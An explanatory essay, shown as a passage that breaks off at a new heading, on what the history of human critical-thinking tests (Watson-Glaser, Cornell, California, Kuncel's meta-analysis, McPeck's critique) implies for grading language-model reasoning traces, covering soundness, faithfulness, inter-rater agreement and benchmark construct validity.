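# What Decades of Testing Human Critical Thinking Imply for Grading Language Model Reasoning

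## What do tests of critical thinking and graded reasoning traces have in common?

Critical thinking is reasoned judgement about what to believe or do. People disagree about its exact definition, but for about a century teachers have tried to develop it, and psychologists and testing companies have built tests to measure it. AI developers now need to measure reasoning too. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Researchers call that text a reasoning trace, and they ask people or other models to grade it to learn how well the model reasons.

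Examiners and AI researchers both have to infer the quality of thinking they can't observe. An examiner infers it from a ticked box or an essay, and an AI researcher from an answer and perhaps a trace. Testing specialists call an unobservable quality that a test is meant to measure a "construct". *Critical Thinking* (Lai, 2011), a literature review for the education company Pearson, reports the philosopher Sharon Bailin's complaint that because nobody can observe thought, psychologists have tended to study its products and to define critical thinking as a list of visible skills. Lai advises test designers to set tasks that require students to give evidence or arguments for their judgements, so that at least part of the reasoning shows.

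*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. It uses the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not speak for much of his life. His reasoning was unimpaired, but other people needed his speech device to follow it. Researchers can, in principle, examine a model's internal activity, which teachers can't do with students. But many companies keep that data private, and specialists find it hard to interpret, so most outside evaluators work from the model's text.

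### From Dewey to the standardized tests

The American philosopher John Dewey introduced "critical thinking" as the name of an educational goal in *How We Think* (1910), though he usually preferred "reflective thinking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry gives his definition as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief or claim to knowledge, including the evidence for it and what follows from it. Dewey described a habit of mind and offered no way to score it.

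In an early attempt at scoring, Goodwin Watson, a psychologist at Columbia University, published six tests of "fair-mindedness" in 1925, designed to detect prejudice on religious and economic questions (Lamont, 2020, *The Construction of 'Critical Thinking'*). Someone who disapproved of faith cures among Roman Catholics but accepted them among Protestant evangelicals showed a lack of fair-mindedness, whether or not faith cures work. Watson did not mark people down for holding a particular opinion.

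In the 1930s, some thirty American secondary schools and school systems took part in the Eight-Year Study, which left them free to change what they taught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History* of the subject, the study's evaluation staff found that many of the schools' aims fell under "clear thinking" or "critical thinking". The staff wrote tests for five overlapping parts of it, including interpreting data and understanding the nature of proof.

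In 1938 Watson and his student Edward Glaser reworked the fair-mindedness material into the Watson-Glaser Tests of Critical Thinking. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which hoped to help citizens resist persuasion, published them. In an experiment Glaser ran that autumn, four classes in the last year of high school took eight units of lessons in critical thinking while four others followed the usual English curriculum. All eight classes took the tests before and after. The classes that took the lessons improved more, and retests suggested that the gain lasted at least six months. Lamont finds the result unsurprising, since both the lessons and the tests included logic.

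Somebody also has to decide what goes into a scored test's answer key. Watson and Glaser submitted their items to a panel of judges and rewrote the disputed ones until the panel agreed. Lamont contrasts this with a test of the "scientific attitude" that Victor Noll published in 1935. Noll asked about everyday matters and relied on his own view of the scientific answer. When a later researcher gave the test to working scientists, they disagreed with many of the published answers. Only the section on accuracy, which called for observations and calculations from data on the page, produced almost no dispute. AI benchmarks rely heavily on mathematics, probably in part because its answer keys are similarly easy to defend when anyone can check them.

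By 1952 Watson and Glaser had removed the remaining questions about people's everyday beliefs from their test. The test had begun as a measure of an attitude, but now it measured only reasoning skill. Lamont saw this loss as a consequence of measurement. Dewey had cared about the process of suspending judgement and weighing alternatives, whereas a test with correct answers scores the outcome, however the test taker reached it.

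Later instruments came mostly from philosophers and psychologists who started with a definition and wrote items to fit it. Robert Ennis defined critical thinking in 1962 as "the correct assessing of statements", divided it into twelve aspects, and later co-wrote the Cornell tests. At the end of the 1980s, Peter Facione assembled 46 other experts for a Delphi process, in which a panel exchanges opinions over several rounds until it reaches a consensus. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test grew out of that work. The demand for such tests came from universities. *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education* (Liu, Frankel and Roohr, 2014) cites a survey of 433 American institutions in which 95% of chief academic officers rated critical thinking among the most important intellectual skills for their students.

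Liu and colleagues at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, catalogued the main tests then in use. Their report also set out a design for a new test, and ETS later released one called HEIghten.

| Instrument | Format | What its makers set out to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal | 80 multiple-choice items; 40 in the short form and in Watson-Glaser II | Inference, recognition of assumptions, deduction, interpretation, evaluation of arguments |
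| Cornell Critical Thinking Tests | Multiple choice: 71 items at Level X (from grade 5), 52 at Level Z (from grade 11) | Induction, deduction, credibility, identification of assumptions; Level Z adds semantics, definition and prediction in planning experiments |
| Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test | One 40-minute essay in response to a letter | Getting the point, seeing reasons and assumptions, offering good reasons, seeing other possibilities, dealing with weak arguments |
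| California Critical Thinking Skills Test | 34 multiple-choice items based on short scenarios | Analysis, evaluation, inference, deduction, induction |
| Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment | 25 everyday scenarios, with open and forced-choice questions or forced-choice only | Verbal reasoning, argument analysis, hypothesis testing, likelihood and uncertainty, decision making and problem solving |
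| Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+) | One 60-minute written performance task and 25 multiple-choice items | Analysis and problem solving, writing, scientific and quantitative reasoning, critical reading, critique of an argument |
| HEIghten Critical Thinking | Selected-response questions on a computer | Analysis of arguments and evidence, implications, construction of arguments, causal explanation |
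| VALUE rubric (Association of American Colleges and Universities) | A general scoring guide with four levels, which teachers apply to their own students' work | A habit of exploring issues, ideas and evidence thoroughly before forming an opinion |

Unlike the other instruments, the VALUE rubric comes with no questions. It is a set of written criteria and score levels, and the teacher supplies the assignment. Most of the other instruments rely wholly or largely on multiple choice, partly because of cost. Liu and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate that scoring ten written answers cost about $30, while scoring enough multiple-choice items to give equally consistent results cost one cent. Graders read test-takers' reasons only in the Ennis-Weir essay, the CLA+ performance task, Halpern's open questions and assignments scored with the VALUE rubric.

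### What a reasoning trace is, and what one can grade in it

AI researchers face the same choice between checking answers and reading reasons. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide a model's work into the query, the trace and the answer. The query is everything the model is given, including any documents that accompany the question. The model produces the trace a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes input for the next. The trace may therefore help the model reach its answer as well as report how it did so. As Nwadike and colleagues explain, one pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, but a model that writes down intermediate results can build on them for as many steps as the problem needs.

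A trace can be prose, program code, or a log of the model's calls to outside tools such as a search engine. Most grading methods require splitting the trace into steps first, but traces have no natural unit. Some researchers split at sentences or blank lines, and others use a second model to mark the boundaries. The choice affects the score, because one wrong sentence counts for more in a trace of five steps than in a trace of fifty.

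A reasoning trace can reach the correct answer through invalid steps. For example, one problem is to find the price of twelve pens when a pack of three costs $2. In one trace, the model divides twelve by three to get four packs, then multiplies by $2 to get $8. In another, it halves twelve to get six, then adds two, and also gets $8.

A grader who only checks the final answer against a reference answer passes both. This method is the counterpart of the multiple-choice test. It is fast and cheap, and developers usually use it to report the "reasoning" performance of new models. Nwadike and colleagues object that the same correct answer can come from memory, from a familiar pattern or from working the problem out, and that the percentage of correct answers does not distinguish between them.

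A grader can instead treat **the trace as an argument** and ask whether its steps are correct and follow from one another. The first pen trace passes and the second fails, much as a mathematics teacher might give no marks for working that reaches the right total by luck. A trace that passes is sound. AI papers often call this property "validity", which can be confused with the validity of a test, a separate idea. Nwadike and colleagues prefer to have a program check the steps where possible, for instance by redoing the arithmetic or verifying a formal proof. Otherwise, they accept a model grader (a language model that scores the work) with a stated rubric, but count the result as weaker evidence.

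They also propose two ways of combining the verdicts on individual steps. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per trace. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is correct. If every trace has ten steps and exactly one is wrong, the step validity rate is 90% and the verified solution rate is zero. A tutor looking for a student's weak spots might want the step validity rate, while an engineer whose system acts on every step would want the verified solution rate.

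Finally, one can treat **the trace as evidence of how the model produced its answer**. A trace is called faithful if its written steps reflect the computation behind the answer. The first pen trace could be sound but unfaithful if the model had met the same question in its training data, recalled "$8" and written steps to match. Teachers see the same problem when a student copies an answer and then supplies neat working. Reading the trace more carefully will not show whether it is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues suggest intervening on a step that ought to matter, say by changing four packs to five, and checking whether the answer changes to $10. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to soundness.

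Because researchers often move from one of these objects to another without saying so, Nwadike and colleagues want authors to label the strength of their evidence. Level 0 reports only final answers. Level 1 adds traces that nobody has checked. Level 2 requires a measure of whether the steps are correct and, where feasible, tests of faithfulness. The gap between Levels 0 and 1 is smaller than it looks, since the model may have generated an unchecked trace to fit its answer.

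### Reliability: would another grader give the same score?

Tests of critical thinking and graded reasoning traces both need to be reliable, meaning that their scores are reasonably consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* supplement distinguishes four forms of reliability, which are consistency across different versions of a test, across the items within it, across occasions, and across graders. A researcher can check the same four forms for a language model by swapping one set of problems for another of the same kind, comparing results from problem to problem, running the same model on the same question again (models often give different responses each time), or giving the same traces to a second grader.

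For two graders the obvious measure is the share of cases on which they agree. It can flatter them. Suppose two people label 100 traces as sound or unsound, with this result:

| | Grader B: sound | Grader B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: sound** | 85 | 5 |
| **Grader A: unsound** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.90. But each of them calls 90% of the traces sound, and two people who did that at random would agree very often. Both would say "sound" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and "unsound" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives an agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as the best-known correction for chance, compares the agreement that the graders achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

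kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, found for example in *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, agreement counts as substantial at 0.6 or above. In the table, at least one grader found fault with 15 traces, but they agreed on only five of those, so the 0.90 agreement rate is close to irrelevant if the purpose is to catch bad reasoning.

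Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. If the same graders had agreed on 45 sound traces and 45 unsound ones and disagreed on the other ten as before, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, and the simplest treats each grader's label as a fair coin toss. Under that definition, the original 100 traces also give 0.80, where Cohen's method gives 0.44. A kappa reported alone is therefore hard to interpret, but readers can judge the agreement for themselves if a study prints the full table of counts.

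Many rubrics use a point scale instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in the work and not from differences between graders. If one of two graders always gives a trace exactly one point less than the other, that gap adds a variance of 0.5. If the differences between traces account for a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Some versions of the statistic ignore a constant gap and would give an ICC of 1. Those versions are suitable for ranking several models when each grader has scored all of them, but they are misleading when a trace must reach a fixed pass mark, because whether it passes then depends on who graded it.

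### Test validity: what does the score mean?

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bathroom scale that is consistent but always shows too low a weight. Similarly, two graders who both reward fluent writing would agree about which traces are best, and a high kappa would not reveal the error.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use. By this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, so one interpretation of a test's scores can be well supported while another is not.

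Liu and colleagues report a study of 84 analysts in a government agency whose scores on the Watson-Glaser test correlated between 0.32 and 0.52 with their supervisors' ratings of their work. These correlations give an employer some evidence for using the test to hire analysts. They give a university no reason to conclude that a rise in its students' scores came from its new philosophy course, or that the students now examine their own opinions more carefully at home. The first claim needs separate evidence, such as a comparison group, and the second needs some observation of behaviour.

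Scores for reasoning traces also need different evidence for different uses. Suppose graders find 90% of a model's steps correct on a set of mathematics problems. To claim that these particular solutions contain few errors, we mainly need evidence that the graders can recognise an error. A company using the score to choose a model for legal work would be claiming much more, that the model reasons well in general, and would need results from other subjects and other kinds of task. Lee and Hockenmaier describe developers who use step scores as a reward in training, which assumes that a model that earns higher scores has become better at reasoning. A safety team might read the traces to find out why a model acted as it did. The 90% would be almost no help to them, because it measures soundness and they need to know whether the traces are faithful.

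## Do critical thinking tests measure one distinct ability?

The makers of the main critical thinking tests started from different definitions. By 1985 Robert Ennis had settled on "reflective and reasonable thinking" about what to believe or do. The psychologist Diane Halpern put more weight on results, defining critical thinking as the use of cognitive skills or strategies that make a desirable outcome more likely. Her definition includes solving problems, calculating likelihoods and making decisions, so her test has sections on uncertainty and decision making that Ennis's Cornell tests lack.

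Peter Facione's Delphi panel for the American Philosophical Association agreed on six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation (checking and correcting one's own thinking). The panel added that a critical thinker need not be good at all six. The California Critical Thinking Skills Test has no scales for interpretation, explanation or self-regulation, and a multiple-choice answer would reveal little about the last two.

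In *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking*, a draft report for the US National Research Council, Kuncel (2011) compared definitions of critical thinking with definitions of intelligence and found considerable overlap. A 1989 definition of intelligence, for instance, describes a general capacity for acquiring knowledge, reasoning and solving problems. Halpern's definition of critical thinking is so broad that it arguably covers all problem solving and judgement. Deciding whether critical thinking is a separate ability therefore requires data.

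### Having a skill and using it

The Delphi panel also agreed on a list of dispositions, including inquisitiveness, concern with staying well informed and alertness to opportunities to think critically. A disposition is the tendency to use a reasoning skill. Kuncel describes the difference between skills and dispositions as "can do" versus "will do". A student may be able to find the flaw in an argument when told to on an exam, yet never look for flaws in arguments she agrees with.

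Facione and his colleagues wrote a separate test for dispositions, the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory. Test takers agree or disagree with 75 statements, which the researchers selected from an initial 225. When almost 8,000 American students took both California tests, the correlation between the total scores was statistically significant but weak. In smaller studies of dental hygiene students, which Liu and colleagues list, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.41.

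The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that teachers must teach both skills and dispositions, because improving one will not improve the other. That may be right, but the correlation could also be weak because the inventory measures dispositions poorly, even if skills and dispositions go together in real life. Unlike the skills test, which has correct answers, the inventory relies on what people say about themselves. Test takers can easily guess which answer makes them look open-minded, and even honest ones may not know how they usually think. Independent studies have also found that the inventory has low reliability. A more direct method would be to put people in a situation that calls for critical thinking and watch what they do. Ennis tried this in the 1990s with promising results, but no standardized test came of it.

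The distinction between ability and tendency also applies to language models. A prompt that tells a model to find the error in an argument tests whether it can find one. To learn whether the model tends to look for errors without being told to, a researcher has to include a bad argument in a request about something else.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

To judge whether a test measures a distinct ability, psychologists check whether its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (**convergent evidence**) and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities (**discriminant evidence**). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a method for checking both, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. For example, scores on a multiple-choice critical thinking test should correlate more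 strongly with scores on a critical thinking essay than with scores on a multiple-choice vocabulary test. If they correlate more strongly with the vocabulary scores, they probably reflect verbal ability or skill at multiple choice.

The table gives the average correlations Kuncel found by pooling the available studies, with the number of studies or samples and the number of people in brackets. The last column gives his comparison figures, several of which come from the SAT, an American university admissions test.

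| Correlated with | Critical thinking skills tests | Critical thinking disposition measures | Ordinary ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other critical thinking skills tests | 0.41 (5; 1,507) | – | – |
| Ordinary ability tests | 0.48 (19; 6,461) | 0.21 (5; 1,425) | 0.50 between SAT reading and SAT mathematics |
| Openness to experience, a personality trait | 0.24 (3; 647) | 0.23 (3; 582) | About 0.30 |
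| Superstitious or paranormal beliefs | −0.19 (5; 497) | – | −0.13 (7; 1,690) |
| Grades in higher education | 0.27 (12; 2,876) | 0.24 (7; 2,250) | 0.26 to 0.33 for single SAT sections |
| Supervisors' ratings of job performance | 0.32 (3; 293), Watson-Glaser only | – | Similar |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea that critical thinking tests measure one distinct ability. The tests correlated 0.41 with each other and 0.48 with ordinary ability tests. The SAT's reading and writing tests, which should measure much the same thing, correlate 0.71. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in a single group of 198 undergraduates. The Watson-Glaser and Ennis-Weir tests correlated 0.37 with each other, but 0.43 and 0.40, respectively, with the verbal part of the SAT.

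The gap between 0.41 and 0.48 is small, and part of it may come from noise. Random error in a test lowers its correlation with everything else. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose that critical thinking tests have a reliability of 0.70 and ordinary ability tests 0.90. The corrected correlations are then 0.41 / 0.70 = 0.59 between critical thinking tests and 0.48 / 0.79 = 0.60 between critical thinking tests and ordinary ability tests, which almost eliminates the gap. Kuncel accepts that lower reliability explains some of the gap, though not all of it. But his argument doesn't depend on the gap. If critical thinking were a distinct ability and these tests measured it, they should correlate clearly more strongly with each other than with ordinary ability tests, and they don't, with or without the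 correction.

Kuncel also did not find that critical thinking tests predict anything that ordinary ability tests miss. They predict grades and job performance reasonably well, but only about as well as the older ability tests do. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with a 2012 study of 131 adults, in which those with higher Halpern scores reported fewer negative life events (a correlation of −0.38). The study did not measure general ability, so the result could simply mean that more able people experience fewer such events.

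### Kuncel's narrower account, and a reply

Kuncel warned that two measures can correlate strongly and still differ in ways that matter. For example, people who are good at algebra tend to be good at calculus, but an algebra test can't replace a calculus test when the job requires calculus. He did not conclude that critical thinking is worthless or that nobody can teach it.

A correlation across people also cannot show what training would do. Nursing students with high SAT scores tend to do better on nursing exams, but they still have to learn nursing. A course can raise every student's knowledge of nursing without changing their general ability or rank order. Critical thinking could work the same way. Direct instruction does raise scores on critical thinking tests, but the instruction often resembles the test, so students may have learned only how to answer its questions.

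He therefore set three conditions for taking a gain in scores seriously. It should predict something important later in life, it should not be explainable by a gain in some other ability, and it should be worth more than the gain from teaching a basic skill such as writing. As far as he knew in 2011, nobody had tested the first or third condition.

Kuncel proposed "a finite set of very specific skills" rather than one general ability. His examples include avoiding the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely), applying the law of large numbers, and telling correlation from causation. A television doctor warned that people who can't walk a quarter of a mile in five minutes are much more likely to die within three years, and offered this as a reason to walk. Someone trained to look for other explanations will notice that serious illness both slows people down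 and kills them. The same training would not have helped Kuncel with his walk-in closet or his staircase to the garage attic, which required many decisions but no statistics. There is a separate dispute about how far any such skill carries over from one subject to another.

Liu and colleagues accepted that there was too little evidence to separate critical thinking from general ability. They called Kuncel's view plausible, but replied that the alternative needs evidence too. Nurses and engineers give different examples of critical thinking, and much of the difference may lie in what they know. Nobody had separated critical thinking from content knowledge well enough to say whether a good critical thinker in nursing would still be one in engineering, given enough training in the content. The reply is fair, but it doesn't change the correlations, and the seller of a general test still has to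 show that it measures something the SAT does not.

### Can a test tell one skill from another?

Several tests also report a separate score for each part of critical thinking, so a teacher can see, for example, that a student is strong in deduction and weak in evaluation. These scores are useful only if each one is reliable. Liu and colleagues cite an independent study that found internal consistency, or how strongly questions on the same scale agree with each other, of only 0.21 to 0.51 for the California subscales. The test's developers had reported 0.68 to 0.70. Another study found values from 0.17 to 0.74 for the five parts of the Watson-Glaser.

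At a reliability of 0.21, the typical error in a student's score is √(1 − 0.21), or about 0.89, of the standard deviation, which is almost as large as the spread between students. A teacher who assigned extra work based on that score would be acting largely on chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that low internal consistency need not count against a test of several abilities, since a person can be good at one and bad at another. That reasoning doesn't apply to a subscale, whose questions are all meant to measure the same skill.

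Researchers can also use factor analysis to check whether inference, deduction and the other parts of the Watson-Glaser are separate skills. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that explain a large set of correlations. If the skills were separate, it should find several dimensions, but a meta-analysis of 60 published studies found only one. This supports using the test's total score, but does not show whether that dimension is critical thinking, general ability or skill with carefully worded questions. Given Kuncel's correlations, general ability is probably a large part of it.

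### "Reasoning" in AI benchmarks

AI developers use "reasoning" much as educators use "critical thinking". They publish benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring method) and report the results as measures of a model's reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, 18.5% of which targeted reasoning. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as little as an argument that the tasks resembled real ones. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

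The review also shows that a benchmark can easily measure more than the ability it is meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for computer data. A model that solves the problem but gets a bracket wrong may lose the mark. Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests for formatting and for any background knowledge a question depends on.

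Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to repeating Kuncel's exercise with machines. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen concerned capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the rest concerned safety. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. For capabilities, rankings often agreed as strongly between groups as within them, so a reasoning benchmark might agree with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format or task structure agreed better than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. Campbell and Fiske designed their comparison to catch this kind of method effect.

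A mislabelled benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. BBQ is a set of questions meant to detect social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on this score were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its reported bias result by making the model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

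Among language models, this kind of overlap may come partly from model size, a factor Kuncel did not face. Models differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Similarly, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate among children aged five to eighteen, because older children are better at all three. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability using data on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Rankings on two tasks correlated 0.64 on average. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns statistically removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the overlap but much of it remains.

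Kearns also ran a factor analysis in the usual way. One dimension accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. An earlier study of 591 models had found a similar dimension and named it "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence. Kearns suspects that such dimensions partly reflect model size, and built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities, with some error, affect scores. With this method, Kearns found three dimensions instead of a single dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with less average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of abilities found in benchmark scores evidently depends a good deal on the assumptions of the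 analysis.

### Which theory of validity?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three views from the philosophy of psychology on what would show that a benchmark measures reasoning.

According to Denny Borsboom's **causal account**, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to particular mechanisms inside a network, but nothing as broad as reasoning.

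In the **inferential account** of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular conclusion or use of the score, not on whether the tested ability exists. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines test validity similarly. Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives researchers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

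Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the three, the **nomological account**, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. In this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations. Researchers first specify what reasoning consists of and how it should relate to other abilities. They then build a benchmark for each part and check whether the scores correlate as expected. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and should be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a benchmark or the theory would be flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

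The choice among these views affects how one reads a result like that of Desai and colleagues. Someone who holds the inferential view could say that a reasoning benchmark is still good enough for choosing the better of two models, since most benchmarks would rank the same one higher. On the nomological account, the theory of human abilities predicts that they correlate, so overlap alone doesn't count against a reasoning benchmark, but reasoning benchmarks should still correlate more with each other than with other benchmarks. Causal theorists such as Borsboom would not accept even that as sufficient, however large the correlations.

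The weak point of Freiesleben's proposal is that he would borrow the network, at least to begin with, from research on human intelligence. He argues that people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they do for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to develop tests and constructs specifically for AI, because the regularities in human behaviour that gave rise to the human constructs may not hold for models. Both sides agree that nobody should assume a human test or theory fits a model without checking, and for published claims about models today, this matters more than their disagreement.

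### What a human test score means for a model

Psychologists already have a way to check whether a test works equally well for two groups, such as native and non-native speakers. A test has **measurement invariance** if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the condition as:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

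Here X is the set of answers, F is the distribution of those answers, ξ is the underlying ability, y is a particular level of it, and g is the group. The equation means that once we know someone's ability, also knowing their group should not change our prediction of their answers.

Suppose people at a certain level of ability correctly answer a question about hidden assumptions 60% of the time and a probability puzzle 30% of the time. A language model at the same level should do the same. But if the puzzle appeared many times in its training data, the model might solve it 95% of the time. Its total score would overstate its ability, so comparing that total with a student's would be a mistake.

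Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate, for each group, how hard each question is and how strongly it is related to ability, then compare the groups' estimates. This requires a sample of many models. Kearns doubts that the available models form a proper population, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and new models keep replacing old ones.

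Most of the direct evidence on invariance concerns personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study that gave a standard questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in human answers, yet the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable. In another study it describes, models shifted their answers towards socially desirable ones, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they worked through more questions. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either the models it considered lack personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them. The California disposition inventory also consists of statements to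 agree or disagree with, so there is good reason to distrust a model's results on it.

Questions with correct answers avoid the problem of test-takers agreeing with every statement, but they can still differ in difficulty for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of questions from easy to hard is often similar for models and people, though how similar varies widely between subjects and tests. In one study, researchers used ten models to estimate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, and the estimates consistently understated how hard the questions were for students. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes early reports of models reaching top human levels on the verbal part of an intelligence test, and later work suggesting that they had exploited statistical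 patterns in the questions. It calls the resulting mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". A person who does brilliantly on hard problems can usually do the easy ones, so a high score is evidence about both, but this inference may fail for a model with a jagged profile.

Few published studies have given models the critical thinking tests themselves. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) gave the Ennis-Weir essay test to an early OpenAI reasoning model. It found that the model did about as well as, or better than, students who had just received special instruction in critical thinking, in groups that averaged 71% and 88%. But the student scores came from other studies, one of them of medical students learning English, so the graders were probably different. The paper recommends a further check by several expert raters. The Ennis-Weir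 has also been in print since 1985, so the model's training data may have included the test or discussions of it.

Many London law firms use the Watson-Glaser to select trainees. Legal Cheek's *AI chatbot successfully answers Watson Glaser test* reports that a student claimed to have scored 70% on a mock version using only ChatGPT's answers, when the usual pass mark was about 75%. Today's models are far stronger and would very likely do better.

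A high score shows that a model can answer questions of this kind, and a law firm should worry about applicants who use a model to take the test. The firm can infer more from a human applicant's score, because studies have linked people's Watson-Glaser scores to ratings from their supervisors, but those studies didn't include models. Before using the score to choose an AI system for legal work, the firm would need to test a range of systems, have lawyers rate the systems' work without knowing the scores, and check whether the systems that scored well also did the job well.

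## Is good reasoning general, or tied to a subject?

The questions on the Watson-Glaser, Cornell and California tests are mostly about everyday matters, and the scores are taken to measure critical thinking in general. A company makes a similar assumption when it describes a mathematics score as a measure of its model's "reasoning". Kuncel doubted that critical thinking is one broad ability and preferred to see it as a set of narrow skills. By then, philosophers of education had been arguing about the question for thirty years.

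### McPeck against general thinking skills

John McPeck, a philosopher of education at the University of Western Ontario, argued in a 1981 book that thinking is always thinking about something, so a teacher who claims to teach "thinking" without a subject is claiming to teach nothing in particular. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, McPeck compares general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". People can be quick at running, typing or changing mufflers, but nobody supposes that a single skill called speed explains all three. In his view, critical thinking consists mainly of knowledge of a field, so schools should drop courses in informal logic and teach history, literature, philosophy and science better.

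He also objected to how test makers arrive at their lists of abilities. "Recognising an assumption" describes an achievement that can come about in many ways. If we hear that someone reached a summit, we don't know whether she climbed or took a helicopter. Spotting an unstated assumption in a lease and spotting one in a physics experiment might have little in common except the phrase that describes them. McPeck traced the five abilities in the 1980 Watson-Glaser manual to a 1954 list, whose compilers had said only that the abilities "appear to be related" to critical thinking.

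Robert Ennis, who co-wrote the Cornell tests, replied that some principles of reasoning don't depend on a subject. If all As are Bs, then anything that is not a B is not an A, whatever A and B stand for. McPeck answered that this was still thinking about an A and a B. That answer preserves his claim that thinking is always about something, but the claim no longer supports his conclusion, because if letters count as a subject, a logic course has a subject too.

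McPeck had a better argument, which the psychologist Dumitru sets out in *The Transfer and the Transferability of Critical Thinking Skills*. A principle of logic can hold in every field, but people who learn it in one field may not think to use it in another, because that depends on psychology rather than logic. McPeck did accept that some knowledge is widely useful. For example, understanding that politicians respond to the need for votes is useful in more places than understanding that a cat is on a mat.

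Another philosopher, Adler, accepted that there is no single skill of reasoning but rejected the conclusion McPeck drew from it. McPeck's inference is weak, because first aid isn't a single skill either and people still run useful courses in it.

### Three claims that people run together

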